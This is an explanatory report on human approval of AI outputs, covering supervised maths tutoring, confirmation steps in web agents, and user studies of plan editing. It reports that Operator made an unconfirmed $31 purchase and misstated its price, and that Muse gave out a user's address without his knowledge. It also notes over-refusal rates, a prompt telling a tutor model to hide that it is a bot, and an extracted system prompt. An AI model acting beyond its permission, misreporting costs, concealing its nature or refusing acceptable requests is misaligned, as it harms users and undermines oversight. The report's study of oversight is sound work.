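Only five of the 926 edits corrected a factual error. The tutors mostly worked on improving the teaching, so the number of mistakes they stopped is a poor measure of what their review achieved.

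### Errors in the messages they approved

The researchers report that those five errors made up 0.1% of all drafts, and they found no harmful content. In most of the errors, the model failed to track the conversation or the exercise. In one draft, the model wrote that a student had answered "Certain", and the tutor changed this to "Impossible". Another draft contained a Chinese word for "triangle".

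However, the researchers describe searching for errors only in the 926 drafts that tutors had changed. If a tutor approved a message with a wrong number in it, that error was not counted. The 0.1% is therefore the share of drafts in which a tutor caught an error, and more drafts could have contained one. The same limit applies to the finding about harmful content, though a tutor would be much less likely to miss that.

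The tutors' catch rate is therefore unknown, and the published figures are consistent with very different values. If one in a thousand of the approved drafts contained an error, the tutors missed about three and caught five, a rate of around 65%. If one in a hundred did, they missed 27 and caught five, a rate of 16%.

Eedi could settle much of this with the messages it already has. Another tutor could check a random sample of 300 approved drafts against the conversations they came from. If she found no errors, Eedi could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in a hundred approved drafts contained an error.

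The approval rate can't show whether the person approving the messages checked them carefully, just as the rejection rate couldn't for the café owner's emails. The small edits are some evidence of attention, since a person who deletes a single emoji has at least looked at the message, but she could do that without checking the arithmetic. The time between each draft and its approval would help, because nobody can read a student's answer and a three-sentence reply in one second, but the researchers don't report those times.

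### The model and the tutor together

No student in the trial chatted with LearnLM unsupervised, so the results reflect the combined work of the model and the tutor. Eedi's announcement accurately credits the "human-AI team". Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes*, a summary for educators, goes too far in suggesting that the AI can be a reliable instructional tool on its own. A critic quoted in Eedi's *AI empowers the teacher so they can help more children* objects that each student in effect had two tutors, which would naturally improve the results.

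Groot's more specific explanation, reported in Eedi's *AI in Education #7*, is that experienced tutors tended to spot the misconception and fix it quickly, while LearnLM asked students to find their own mistake. This is plausible. All five tutors the researchers interviewed mentioned the model's questions, and some said they had learned from them. If those tutors then asked similar questions in their own chats, the trial would have underestimated the difference.

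The tutors' most common edit was to cut the questioning short. If the questions caused the gain, some of those edits may have reduced it. But if students would otherwise have lost patience and stopped reading, the edits may be why the questions worked. An unsupervised group would help to answer this, but it would expose children to unchecked messages. A safer test would include a group in which tutors read every draft but may change only false or harmful ones. Comparing that group with the fully supervised one would show the effect of the other edits.

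Other studies differ on whether AI tutors teach as well as human ones. In *StudentBench* (2026), models planned and taught lessons for the GRE, an American test for graduate applicants, and their students gained as much as those of human tutors. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (December 2026) reports that AI maths teaching was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Neither result shows how 13-year-olds on Eedi would have done without the tutors.

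Another design, Stanford's Tutor CoPilot, shows the tutor three suggested replies, and she can pick one, edit it or ask for new ones. In a trial with 1,000 primary school pupils, those whose tutors had the tool were four percentage points more likely to master a topic, according to Stanford SCALE. The gain was up to nine points for pupils of less experienced and lower-rated tutors. Three suggestions take longer to read than one. But the tutor has to choose before she can send anything, so she probably pays more attention to how they differ, though this doesn't help if all three contain the same mistake.

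### Several chats at once

Supervision makes tutoring cheaper only if each tutor can handle more students. In the post-trial survey, 14 of the 17 tutors said LearnLM's most useful feature was support for several students at once. The trial couldn't measure whether supervising let tutors handle more students, because they switched between writing and supervising within the same lesson.

The researchers therefore ran a small simulation afterwards. Six tutors worked as usual and six others played students, opening a new chat every minute. The test stopped when the working tutor pressed a "HELP" button or left a student waiting for more than a minute.

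| | Tutor alone | Tutor supervising LearnLM |
|---|---|---|
| Chats at the same time | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Length of a chat | 3.9 minutes | 5.1 minutes |
| Chats per hour | 35.4 | 41.2 |
| Cost per chat | £0.997 | £0.861 |

A supervising tutor handled about 50% more chats at once, but each took longer, so she completed only 16% more per hour. The time saved is modest given the extra source of errors, though the students may also have learned more.

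The pace leaves little time for checking. A typical supervised chat had about eight turns, which means four to eight drafts, depending on whether that number includes the student's turns. At 41 chats an hour, the tutor has to deal with a draft every 11 to 22 seconds. In that time she also has to read the student's last message and remember which of three or four conversations she is in.

The simulation measured when tutors became too slow but not when they became careless, so a tutor who approved every draft unread could have lasted longest. Approval fatigue can also set in when the pace is comfortable. To find how many chats a person can properly supervise, the researchers would need to plant errors in the drafts and see at what workload tutors start to miss them.

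### The second trial

Eedi and Google DeepMind began a larger trial in spring 2026. Eedi's *Launched* gives its size as 1,525 students in ten schools, more than the 1,200 or so that Brazão (2026) had planned for in the trial's registration, *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*. It compares four conditions:

- videos and practice questions
- an AI tutor that knows the question and the likely misconception
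- an AI tutor that also knows the student's history
- a human tutor alone

In both AI conditions, a tutor reviewed every message before it reached the student and could edit or reject it.

Eedi promised results for summer 2026 and later for September, but none seem to have appeared by early December. They should be more informative about learning, because each student stays in one condition throughout and the main outcome is a standardised maths test instead of the next question on the platform. But this trial also has no unsupervised group, so it can't separate the model's contribution from the tutor's. Its main purpose is to compare the two AI conditions. If the student's history helps the model, it will have some of the knowledge that only the tutors had in 2025, and the tutors may find less to change.

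Eedi also plans to stop checking every message. Its newsletter describes a future system in which the AI runs by itself and a human moderator steps in when a conversation goes off track. A trial that started in September 2026 may already be close to this. Its registration, *Bridging the Gap* (Goel, 2026), describes about 15,000 students in 28 schools, roughly half of them using Eedi. The AI tutor opens a chat after a wrong answer, and a human tutor joins if the student asks for help. The registration doesn't mention anyone approving messages. If each of the 7,000 or so students using Eedi had one chat a week, approving every message would take tutors about 170 hours a week at the simulated pace.

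This change may be reasonable for factual errors alone, since a wrong number in a chat usually does little harm and someone can correct it in the next message. But most of the tutors' edits in 2025 would be hard to replace with an automatic alarm. A message that asks one question too many contains nothing false or rude for software to detect, yet a bored student may just leave.

### Approving for someone else

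The café owner could check her own email because she knew how many cups she needed. Rose can't check an explanation of negative numbers, because she is in the chat to get help with them. She would notice if the tutor misquoted her answer, but probably not if it taught her a wrong rule. A professional therefore has to approve the message for her, as a doctor signs a discharge summary for a patient.

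The professional knows the subject better but is less likely to notice her own mistakes. If the café owner approves an order for 41 cases, she discovers the mistake when they arrive, but if a tutor approves a misleading explanation, Rose may leave the chat with a new misconception without either of them knowing. The platform records whether students get the next question right, so it could reduce this problem by showing tutors the chats after which students failed again, along with the messages the tutors approved.

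Rose also can't tell how closely anyone has read the messages she receives. The researchers told students before the trial that their tutors might use AI, but the chat looked the same whether a tutor wrote the messages or approved them. The prompt instructed LearnLM to present itself as a named tutor and not to reveal that it was a bot. One of the prompt's sample replies to rude students was "please remember you are speaking to a real person!" That was partly true because a tutor approved each message, but it would be false in an unsupervised chat.

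## Web agents that ask before buying or sending

The tutors could approve everything LearnLM wrote because it wrote only short messages. A web agent, a model that operates a browser, may click, scroll and type a hundred times to buy one pair of shoes, and users don't want to approve every action. The agent has to recognise the few consequential steps and stop for approval before taking them. If it doesn't stop, the user can't catch a mistake before it takes effect.

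OpenAI released its first web agent, Operator, in January 2025 and replaced it with ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Dots, which keep working when the user is away, followed in September 2026.

### From the basket to the order

To decide where Operator should stop, OpenAI sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) uses a shoe purchase as its example. The wrong pair would be a nuisance to return, so the order needs a confirmation. The steps before it don't:

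| Step | What Operator should do |
|---|---|
| Search for the shoes | Go ahead |
| Put a pair in the basket | Go ahead |
| Log in to the shop | Hand the browser to the user, who types the password |
| Open the checkout page | Go ahead |
| Place the order | Stop and ask |

The model learned partly in training which steps to confirm with the user. When OpenAI moved Operator to a newer model, o3, in May 2025, it described training data made to teach the model when to confirm and when to refuse (OpenAI, 2025). The data isn't public, but one example might pair a screen showing a "Place order" button with a question to the user, and another might pair a screen showing "Add to basket" with a click.

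Operator also had written instructions, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger extracted and Willison published in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*. They required it to ask the user before the final step of any task with external side effects, such as a purchase, a deletion or a message. They also included the line "Do not confirm before adding items to a cart".

The model still has to work out which step is the final one. A button marked "Continue" may open another page or complete the order, and "Buy now" can skip the basket. Operator had to judge this from a screenshot.

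A rule about final steps also works better for purchases than for privacy. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) warns that the agent could type private information into an online form when the user didn't expect to share it. The agent shared nothing by mistake in the eight tasks OpenAI tried where this was likely, but eight is a small number of tests for a risk that can arise on almost any website.

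### Tasks it refuses and sites the user must watch

OpenAI decided that asking for confirmation wasn't enough for some tasks, so it intended Operator to refuse to trade stocks, make bank transfers or take high-stakes decisions. In a test with artificial examples, it refused 94% of such tasks.

The refusal rate rose and then fell in later versions. In the July 2025 tests of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, the original Operator refused 92%, the o3 version 98% and ChatGPT agent 89%. If the agent fails to refuse, it should still ask before completing the transfer, but the user then has to stop a transaction that OpenAI had thought too risky to offer.

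The other safeguard, "watch mode", pauses the agent on sensitive sites such as email if the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. With ChatGPT agent, watch mode stays on for the rest of the task once the agent has entered such a site. This keeps the user at the screen, where she can interrupt a bad step that the model hasn't flagged as consequential, but it doesn't ensure that she is watching.

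### How often the agents asked

OpenAI first ran Operator without safeguards on 100 typical requests. It made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. The user could have undone eight of them within minutes, but the other five were serious or hard to reverse:

- one email to the wrong recipient
- two bulk removals of email labels
- one reminder to take medication, set for the wrong date
- one wrong item in a food order

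OpenAI tested the confirmations on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. On average, the model asked for confirmation at 92% of the steps that needed it, a measure called recall. If each task contained one such step, the model went ahead without asking in about 49 tasks.

OpenAI repeated the test for the o3 version and published another set of results with ChatGPT agent:

| Model | Recall when OpenAI released it | Recall in the July 2025 card |
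|---|---|---|
| Operator with GPT-4o | 92% | 90.8% |
| Operator with o3 | 94% | 92.1% |
| ChatGPT agent | 91.0% | 91.0% |

The two Operator models scored lower in July than in their own cards, so OpenAI had probably changed the test or the grading. With about 600 tasks, differences of one or two points could also be due to chance. The table therefore shows no clear progress between January and July. OpenAI says the 91.0% is too low because many of the apparent failures were errors in the evaluation.

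The agents did better on the most consequential steps. The o3 version asked before every financial transaction in the test, but if these made up one category of about 30 tasks, its true failure rate could still be nearly 10%. ChatGPT agent scored 100% for both financial transactions and changes to permissions, such as who can open a document, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. A score of 99.9% normally requires at least several hundred attempts, so the result for messages, at least, seems to come from a larger sample.

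OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. It doesn't explain the calculation, but the figure is close to the 92% recall, which suggests that it assumes users catch nearly every mistake they are asked about. In general,

share of mistakes stopped = recall × catch rate.

Of the five serious mistakes in 100 tasks, 2.7 would still happen if the model asked 92% of the time and the user caught half of the mistakes she saw. If the model always asked, that would only fall to 2.5. If it still asked 92% of the time but the user caught nine in ten, it would fall to 0.9. OpenAI measured how often the model asks, but not how often users catch the mistakes they are shown.

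### Asking when there is no need

An agent can also ask too often. One that stopped before every click would have perfect recall, but its users would soon approve its requests without reading them. Detecting this problem would require precision, the share of the model's questions that were needed, which OpenAI does not report in any of the three cards.

Precision can be low even if the agent rarely asks by mistake, because most steps are harmless. Suppose a purchase takes 40 steps and only the last needs confirmation. If the agent asks needlessly before 5% of the other 39, the user gets about two unnecessary questions for every useful one.

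OpenAI did measure needless refusals. In its tests of harmful tasks, the original Operator refused 30% of acceptable requests and the o3 version 13%, while the o3 version refused at least as many of the harmful ones. The model had therefore become better at telling the two apart, not just more permissive. Measuring needless confirmations alongside recall would similarly show whether a rise in recall came from better judgement or only from asking more often.

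### The 31-dollar eggs

In February 2025, soon after its release, Operator bought something without asking. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist, describes this in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). He gave Operator his address and told it to search for the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He also logged in to his grocery delivery services, without thinking about the credit cards saved there.

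Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price. Instead it switched to Instacart, and he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his phone showed a credit card charge. Operator had chosen a dozen eggs for $13.19, and fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43.

OpenAI said that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", and promised stricter requirements and better detection of ambiguous requests. A new model achieved the perfect score on financial transactions three months later, so the changes may have helped.

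Two other safeguards could have stopped the purchase. If watch mode had covered Instacart, Operator would have paused when Fowler left, and without a saved card, it could not have paid. AARP's *Are You Ready to Let an AI Agent Shop for You?* describes tests in which Operator prepared to buy a laptop, flights and groceries, then waited for permission and payment details, which the reporter didn't give. Those tests show that Operator often did stop to ask, but it had no card to charge, so it could not have spent any money even if it hadn't asked.

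A confirmation might not have given Fowler the right price, either. Operator reported the total as $19.68, which was almost $12 too low, probably because the checkout screen didn't show some of the fees. If it had asked him to confirm the order at that price, he would probably still have refused, since he had only asked for a search, but someone who did want eggs might have agreed.

Operator made a similar mistake with Fowler's internet bill. It told him a plan cost $13 a month, when the page listed it as $13 *less* than his current plan. He noticed because $13 seemed too cheap, and he checked the browser window. When a model bases its question on a misreading of a page, the user needs to see the page itself to catch the error.

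### A separate guard in Magentic-UI

In Operator, the same model carried out the task and decided when to ask the user for confirmation. Magentic-UI, Microsoft's prototype, separates these jobs. It uses fixed labels to decide the clear cases and a second language model to judge doubtful ones, such as a click on "Place order".

A second model helps most if its mistakes differ from the first one's. If each missed 8% of consequential steps independently, both would miss the same step only 0.64% of the time. In practice, a confusing checkout page may well mislead both. Under the fixed labels, an upload always needs approval, even if both models misread the page.

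Plan approval gives Magentic-UI's user another chance to prevent a purchase. For Fowler's request, the plan should have been to compare prices and report the cheapest. He could have deleted any step for placing an order, and without such a step, the agent would have needed his approval to change the plan before buying the eggs. That second protection depends on the model detecting that it is departing from the plan.

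Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI on GAIA, a set of research questions that require browsing and reading files. It answered 30.3% correctly on its own and 51.9% with a simulated user, a language model given extra information about each task. It asked this user for help in only about 10% of the tasks, so those requests could explain at most about ten points of the gain. Most of the rest presumably came from the simulated user's changes to the plans.

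This result supports involving a person early, at least if that person knows something useful. It shows little about the guards, because answering a research question rarely involves an irreversible step. Also, unlike a real user, a simulated one doesn't get tired or walk away from the computer.

### What Dots and Muse ask for in late 2026

Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that Dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps and ask for approval before sensitive actions. When the user isn't working with her Dot, it looks for ways to help, but only with read-only tools. In *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, Reynar (2026) quotes an example from OpenAI in which a Dot noticed that a tester had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it once he approved. As with the shoe purchase, the agent asked for approval before the consequential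 step, but nobody had asked for the invoice, so the tester had to decide whether he wanted it sent at all, as well as whether it was correct.

For purchases, OpenAI no longer relies only on the model's judgement. In November 2026 it launched ChatGPT Wallet, at first for US subscribers to its Pro plan. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, describes how a purchase works:

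1. The user reviews the items, the total and the card.
2. She approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint, and the system records what she allowed.
3. The payment network issues a token, a substitute card number that the shop can charge. Neither the shop nor the agent sees the real one.

The token comes only after the approval, so a Dot that doesn't ask can't pay through the Wallet. Recall for Wallet payments should therefore be 100%. But Fowler's eggs were charged to a card he had saved with Instacart. A Dot with access to such an account could presumably still order without using the Wallet, so the user would depend on the model to ask.

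A fingerprint also proves only that the user was present. It takes more effort than a click, but people unlock their phones the same way many times a day, so the gesture may become automatic.

Meta's agent, Muse, has a similar rule. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), citing Meta's documents, reports that each purchase needs a separate approval, even if the user has connected the shop and saved a payment method. Users can pay with a virtual card that works only for the approved purchase, which limits what a mistaken or manipulated agent can spend. The user still has to check the order because, as GeekRadar points out, an order for the wrong shoe size can look plausible when the price is right.

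Both companies let users grant some standing permissions, which apply until the user withdraws them:

| | Dots | Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Without a new question | Read connected apps and prepare work | Read a connected inbox, compare products and prepare an order, even with the app closed |
| With approval each time | Wallet purchases and other sensitive actions | Purchases |
| Other controls | A record of each approved purchase | Separate permissions to read and to send email, a log of actions, and a button to stop the task |

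Standing permissions will probably grow. OpenAI expects users eventually to let agents make purchases without asking, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. A $50 weekly limit for groceries would spare a user many routine questions, but it would also have allowed the purchase of the $31 eggs. OpenAI already offers business customers shared agents and lets users choose when these need permission. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents* notes that sending an email can require approval, so whether anyone checks the email first depends on a setting someone chose earlier.

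Such a permission may have caused a problem in September 2026, when Matt Robb used Muse to handle something he was selling on Facebook Marketplace. Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed on a price, shared Robb's address and arranged a pickup, but Robb didn't realise anyone was coming. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reports that Meta was investigating, and that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted on one Robb had already given.

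Under either explanation, the purchase rule has a gap. Robb wasn't buying anything, so there was no checkout where the software could require his approval. The consequential step was an ordinary chat message giving the buyer the address, which Robb couldn't take back once the buyer had read it. If he had authorised Muse to arrange the sale, he probably did so before there was a buyer, a price or a pickup time to consider. A safer permission would let the agent negotiate down to a minimum price but require a new approval before it gives out an address.

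## An experiment on whether users improve the plans they approve

Magentic-UI and the robot that wiped a tray both let users edit a plan before it runs. Editing only helps if it makes the plan better. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether it does with 248 paid participants from an online panel. On average, the plans that people could edit were slightly worse afterward than the originals.

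### What people could change

The assistant in the experiment ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and worked in a simulation, so no real money changed hands. It had six everyday tasks, each with a plan that a model had already written. A plan consisted of numbered main steps with smaller steps underneath, and the software turned each main step into exactly one action, such as a payment. Each participant belonged to one of four groups:

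| Group | Edits the plan | Approves each action | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | No | No | 63 |
| Step approval | No | Yes | 64 |
| Plan editing | Yes | No | 61 |
| Both | Yes | Yes | 60 |

People who edited the plan could rewrite, add or delete steps, or split one main step into two. People who approved actions saw each one on a card with its details filled in. They could let it proceed, ask in words for a different one, or pick an action from a list and fill in the details themselves. If they disliked the result, they could repeat the step, but they couldn't go back and change the plan.

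He and colleagues graded every plan from 1 to 5. A plan scored 1 if it didn't cover the task, 2 if it broke the format, 3 if a step called for the wrong action, 4 if a detail was missing or wrong, and 5 if it was complete. Execution accuracy was the share of runs with the right result, and harmless extras such as another flight search didn't count as errors.

Participants also said, yes or no, whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome, and later whether they trusted the execution. Trust is calibrated if it matches the facts. For plans,

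calibrated trust = share of answers that are "yes" to a plan graded 5 or "no" to a plan graded lower.

Three of the original plans were good and three were faulty, so a person who trusted all six would score 50%.

### Two currency trades in one step

In one task, the user wants to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan has two main steps, "Log in to user account" and "Conduct foreign exchange transactions". The second contains both trades as smaller steps, with the right currencies and amounts. It reads well, but the software makes only one action out of each main step:

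| Main step | Original plan | Plan after splitting step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logs in | Logs in |
| 2 | Buys 10,000 euros | Buys 10,000 euros |
| 3 | (no such step) | Sells 5,000 dollars |

People who only approved actions saw a correct login and a correct purchase, and then the run ended. They had no way to add the sale, so none of them succeeded.

People who could edit the plan had a "Split step" button for this repair, and the tutorial had explained the rule about one action per step. Still, only about 12% of them ended up with both trades.

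### Repaired plans and damaged ones

Execution accuracy varied much more between tasks than between groups:

| Task | Fault in the original plan | Automatic | Step approval | Plan editing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Two trades in one step | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card | No step to look up the full card number | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | A last step that fits no available action | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
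| Set alarms | None | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | None | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | None | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The four averages did not differ significantly. Plan editing significantly changed accuracy in only two tasks. It raised accuracy on the currency trades and lowered it on the alarms, where the original plan was already complete. Edits lowered the average grade of the alarm plan from 5.0 to 4.3 in one group and 4.8 in the other. They also lowered the grades of the other two good plans.

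Participants probably edited good plans because they expected to find something wrong. They had editing tools and earned a small bonus for every high-quality plan. They used the delete button 394 times, more than the add and split buttons combined, although deleting a step was the recommended repair for only one of the six plans. The interface had no undo button, and some participants asked for one.

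Step approval clearly helped only with the trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the assistant usually chose the first itinerary offered, although the second matched the request. A person who compared the card with the request could correct this before the assistant booked hotels. Success rose from about 5% to 23%, so more than three quarters of the people who approved each action still got the wrong result.

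*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a design guide, cites this experiment when it recommends automatic planning with users involved in execution for many critical systems. The results hardly support that, since the group that worked this way got 53% of tasks right, compared with 54% for the group that did nothing. The experiment better supports putting a confirmation point wherever the assistant has to choose between options that the user can compare with her request.

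### Why the faulty plans won trust

Calibrated trust in the plans was no better than if everyone had trusted everything:

| Task | Automatic | Step approval | Plan editing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 11% | 20% | 13% | 27% |
| Pay a credit card | 21% | 11% | 20% | 17% |
| Book a TV repair | 10% | 3% | 10% | 7% |
| Set alarms | 94% | 97% | 80% | 90% |
| Book flights | 87% | 84% | 90% | 82% |
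| Plan a trip to Japan | 81% | 81% | 85% | 75% |
| Average | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Everyone in the two groups that couldn't edit plans judged the same six originals. They trusted the good plans 87% of the time and the faulty ones equally often. If a "no" had stopped the plan, they would have caught 13% of the faulty plans and wrongly stopped 13% of the good ones. By comparison, asking in the café example was worthwhile only if the owner caught more than a quarter of the errors.

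He and colleagues think people trusted the faulty plans because they looked plausible. These plans were all well organised and covered most of the request. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement".

The faults were also hard to see in the plan's text. The repair plan ended with a seemingly harmless step to notify the user of the reservation number. But the assistant had no action for notifying anyone, so in the example run it submitted the repair request a second time. As with the robots, the problem lay in how the software turned the words into actions. He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action next to each step while the user can still edit the plan.

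The measure is somewhat unfair to the participants because the question was about the outcome, but the right answer depended on the plan's grade. The credit card plan was graded as faulty, yet 78% of its automatic runs succeeded, so people had some reason to trust it. Trust in the plan for the trip to Japan counted as calibrated, although nearly every automatic run failed.

Calibrated trust in the execution, judged by actual results, was higher, at 64% to 66%, but it also didn't differ significantly between the groups. Involvement made the work more demanding. It also made people less confident in general, but no better at telling which results to doubt. People who reported more experience with automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging the results.

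### The plan people prefer and the plan that helps

People might find it easier to choose between two plans than to judge one. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, with 126 people and 300questions, half maths and half trivia. Each question came with two model-written plans. Participants picked the plan they expected to help them more, and then received one of the two at random. They followed it step by step, using a calculator or a web search, and had three minutes to answer.

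Different people used the two plans, so a plan could look helpful just because it went to better solvers. Balepur and colleagues corrected for this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In simplified form,

P(right at the first try) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β)))

where θ is the person's skill, β is the difficulty of the question with that plan, and γ is how strongly skill matters. If γ is 1, a person with skill 1 has a 73% chance at difficulty 0 and a 50% chance at difficulty 1. A similar formula covers the time people took to reach a right answer. Of two plans for the same question, the one with the lower β is more helpful.

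The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52.0% of the maths questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions. Guessing would give 50%, and with 150 questions of each kind, neither figure is clearly better than that. Some of the disagreement may be noise. Only eight or nine people on average tried each plan, so the "more helpful" label must sometimes be wrong. But people were also about as fast and accurate with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had picked, and that comparison doesn't use the label.

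One maths problem was to find a basketball player's average number of three-pointers per game, given that she scores 345 points in 15 games and makes four free throws and five two-pointers per game. Most people preferred the plan that works with the season's total and divides by the number of games at the end. The other plan starts with 23 points per game, subtracts 14 for the free throws and two-pointers, and divides the remaining 9 by 3. Both methods are correct, but accuracy was 30% with the preferred plan and 100% with the other. Balepur and colleagues suggest that people chose the more familiar method.

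People also tended to prefer short plans and, for trivia, plans that repeated words from the question. These features poorly predicted which plan helped. Some problems appeared only when someone used the plan, such as a reasonable search leading to the wrong Wikipedia page.

In plan approval, software carries out the plan, so the paper's more relevant comparison is the one in which an agent based on GPT-4o followed the same plans. People preferred the plan that worked better for the agent on 55.3% of maths questions and 49.0% of trivia questions. Offering a user two plans therefore does little to catch errors. It still makes sense when the plans achieve different things, such as booking a morning or an evening flight, because the system then needs the user's preference.

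### Which editing tools people liked

He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, studied how people repair plans when they have several tools for it. (This is Zeyu He of Penn State University, not Gaole He of Delft, who led the 2025 experiment.) Their system divides a question among models that search, calculate, write code or apply common sense, and it shows the plan as boxes joined by lines. Thirteen people at a research lab each worked on eight plans that could contain errors. For four of them they had only the first two tools in this table, and for the other four they had all of them:

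| Tool | What happens | Ease of use, out of 7 | Overall favourite of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual editing | The user changes boxes and lines | 5.2 | 0 people |
| Feedback on the whole plan | The model rewrites everything | 5.8 | 4 people |
| Feedback on a selected part | The model rewrites only that part | 5.8 | 4 people |
| Automatic splitting and merging | The model divides one box or combines several | 6.0 | 5 people |

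No participant liked manual editing best, but participants relied on it for small repairs because they knew exactly what it would do. They typically asked the model for a large change and then fixed the details by hand. One person compared a rewrite of the whole plan to "rolling a dice".

The additional tools made editing feel easier but didn't improve the results. Participants reached the right answer in 37 of 52 tasks with the basic tools and in 33 of 52 with the full set. With so few people, that difference could easily be due to chance.

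In a separate test without users, Zeyu He and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback on maths questions. Rewriting the whole plan led to a right answer 84% of the time, compared with 55% for rewriting a selected part. When rewriting a part, the model wasn't shown the rest of the plan, so its new steps often didn't fit. But rewriting only a part keeps the rest of the plan unchanged, so the user has less to reread.

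Participants could also run a single step, look at the result and return to the plan. Ten of the 13 reviewed the plan before running it, while three ran it early to see what would go wrong. Gaole He and colleagues didn't allow this kind of trial run, though one of their participants asked for it. In the currency task, it would have shown one trade instead of two. With real money, the trial would have to be simulated, because an actual run would buy the euros.

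The 2026 participants checked their results less as the sessions went on. Early on, they recalculated numbers and opened the output of individual steps, but later they often accepted answers that looked plausible. The sessions lasted between 70 and 171 minutes, so the participants were probably tired. *Waypoint* (2026), a study of planning with coding agents, cites evidence of a similar change over a longer period. As developers saw more code changes written by agents, they approved more of them and wrote fewer comments on individual lines.

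### What has dated and what may last

The accuracy figures from 2025 are out of date. Zeyu He and colleagues had three models write plans for the same 200 questions:

| Model | Faulty plans | Plans the software couldn't read |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51 | 16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 5 | 0 |

The 2025 assistant used the oldest of these models. It failed in about a third of runs even when the plan had the top grade, mostly because it filled in a wrong detail or couldn't produce a valid action. A current model would make far fewer of these mistakes, and it could probably handle two trades in one step if the software allowed it.

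The findings about people depend less on the model. Readers will probably keep trusting well-organised text and preferring familiar methods, whichever model wrote the plan. It is less certain how strong these tendencies are outside a study. The 2025 participants earned £8.10 an hour plus five pence for each good plan and each correct result, and they handled other people's requests. Someone exchanging her own money would probably read more carefully. But the participants were probably also more careful than the average recruit, because the researchers kept only 248 of the 347 people they recruited. They removed everyone who failed an attention check and four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans.

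The experiment also can't show whether risk makes people better at spotting faults, because all three tasks that people in a pilot study rated as riskier had faulty plans and all three safer tasks had good ones. Participants who saw more risk in a task did trust its plan less often. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, reports that whether an action could be undone mattered more than how much was at stake, but a simulation has no real stakes or irreversible actions.

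As models improve, the damage users do to good plans matters more. In the 2025 experiment, plan editing raised success on the currency task by about 11 percentage points and lowered it on the alarm task by about 14. If editing helped faulty plans and harmed good ones at these rates, and 25 of 1,000 plans were faulty, as with GPT-5-mini, it would rescue about three tasks and spoil more than 130. In practice, users would learn that most plans are fine and edit fewer, but they would probably also read them less closely and miss more of the 25 faulty ones.

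## Calculating when to interrupt the user

Approving a plan beforehand can't catch the mistakes an agent makes while carrying it out. The user could check for those after every step, which takes a lot of time, or only at the end, when an early mistake may have spoiled everything after it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) calculate at which steps the user should check to keep the total time lowest. Their calculation covers a sequence of dependent steps, unlike Horvitz's comparison, which covered a single decision to ask or act.

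### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people use three existing agents for tasks such as booking a trip, turning invoices into a spreadsheet and filling an online basket with ingredients for a pizza. In the pizza task, the agent reported adding items that weren't in the basket at the end. With some exceptions, people dealt with errors like this in four stages:

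1. Confirm: the user compares the current state of the work with the list of things the agent has done.
2. Diagnose: if something is wrong, she goes through the steps in order until she finds the first bad one.
3. Correct: she tells the agent what went wrong.
4. Redo: the agent repeats that step and the ones after it.

Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. But one said that if every step needed a check, doing the job by hand would be better.

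### The formula

Suppose the user knows that everything up to step i is right, and the agent next stops after step j. Confirming takes time c, inspecting one step during diagnosis takes d, and repeating one step takes r. The expected time from here to the end of the task is

T(i, j) = c + P(i, j) × V(j) + Σ F(m) × [(m − i) × d + (j − m + 1) × r + V(m)]

where the sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j, and

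- P(i, j) is the chance that all the steps from i + 1 to j are right
- F(m) is the chance that step m is the first wrong one
- V(j) is the expected time still to come after step j if the later stops are the best possible ones. It is zero after the last step.

The user always spends c on the confirmation. If the agent has made no mistakes, only the rest of the task remains. If step m was the first mistake, the user inspects the steps up to m, the agent repeats steps m to j, and the task continues from there.

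The formula leaves out the first run of each step and the time the user needs to explain the correction, because those are the same for every schedule. It also assumes that a corrected step is right. In Zhou and colleagues' version, the agent resumes just before that step, which could fail again. Allowing for another failure makes all the times longer but doesn't change where the checks go in the example below.

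The best point for the first interruption depends on the best points for later ones, so the calculation starts at the end of the task, where there is only one choice, and works backwards.

### Five steps, worked backwards

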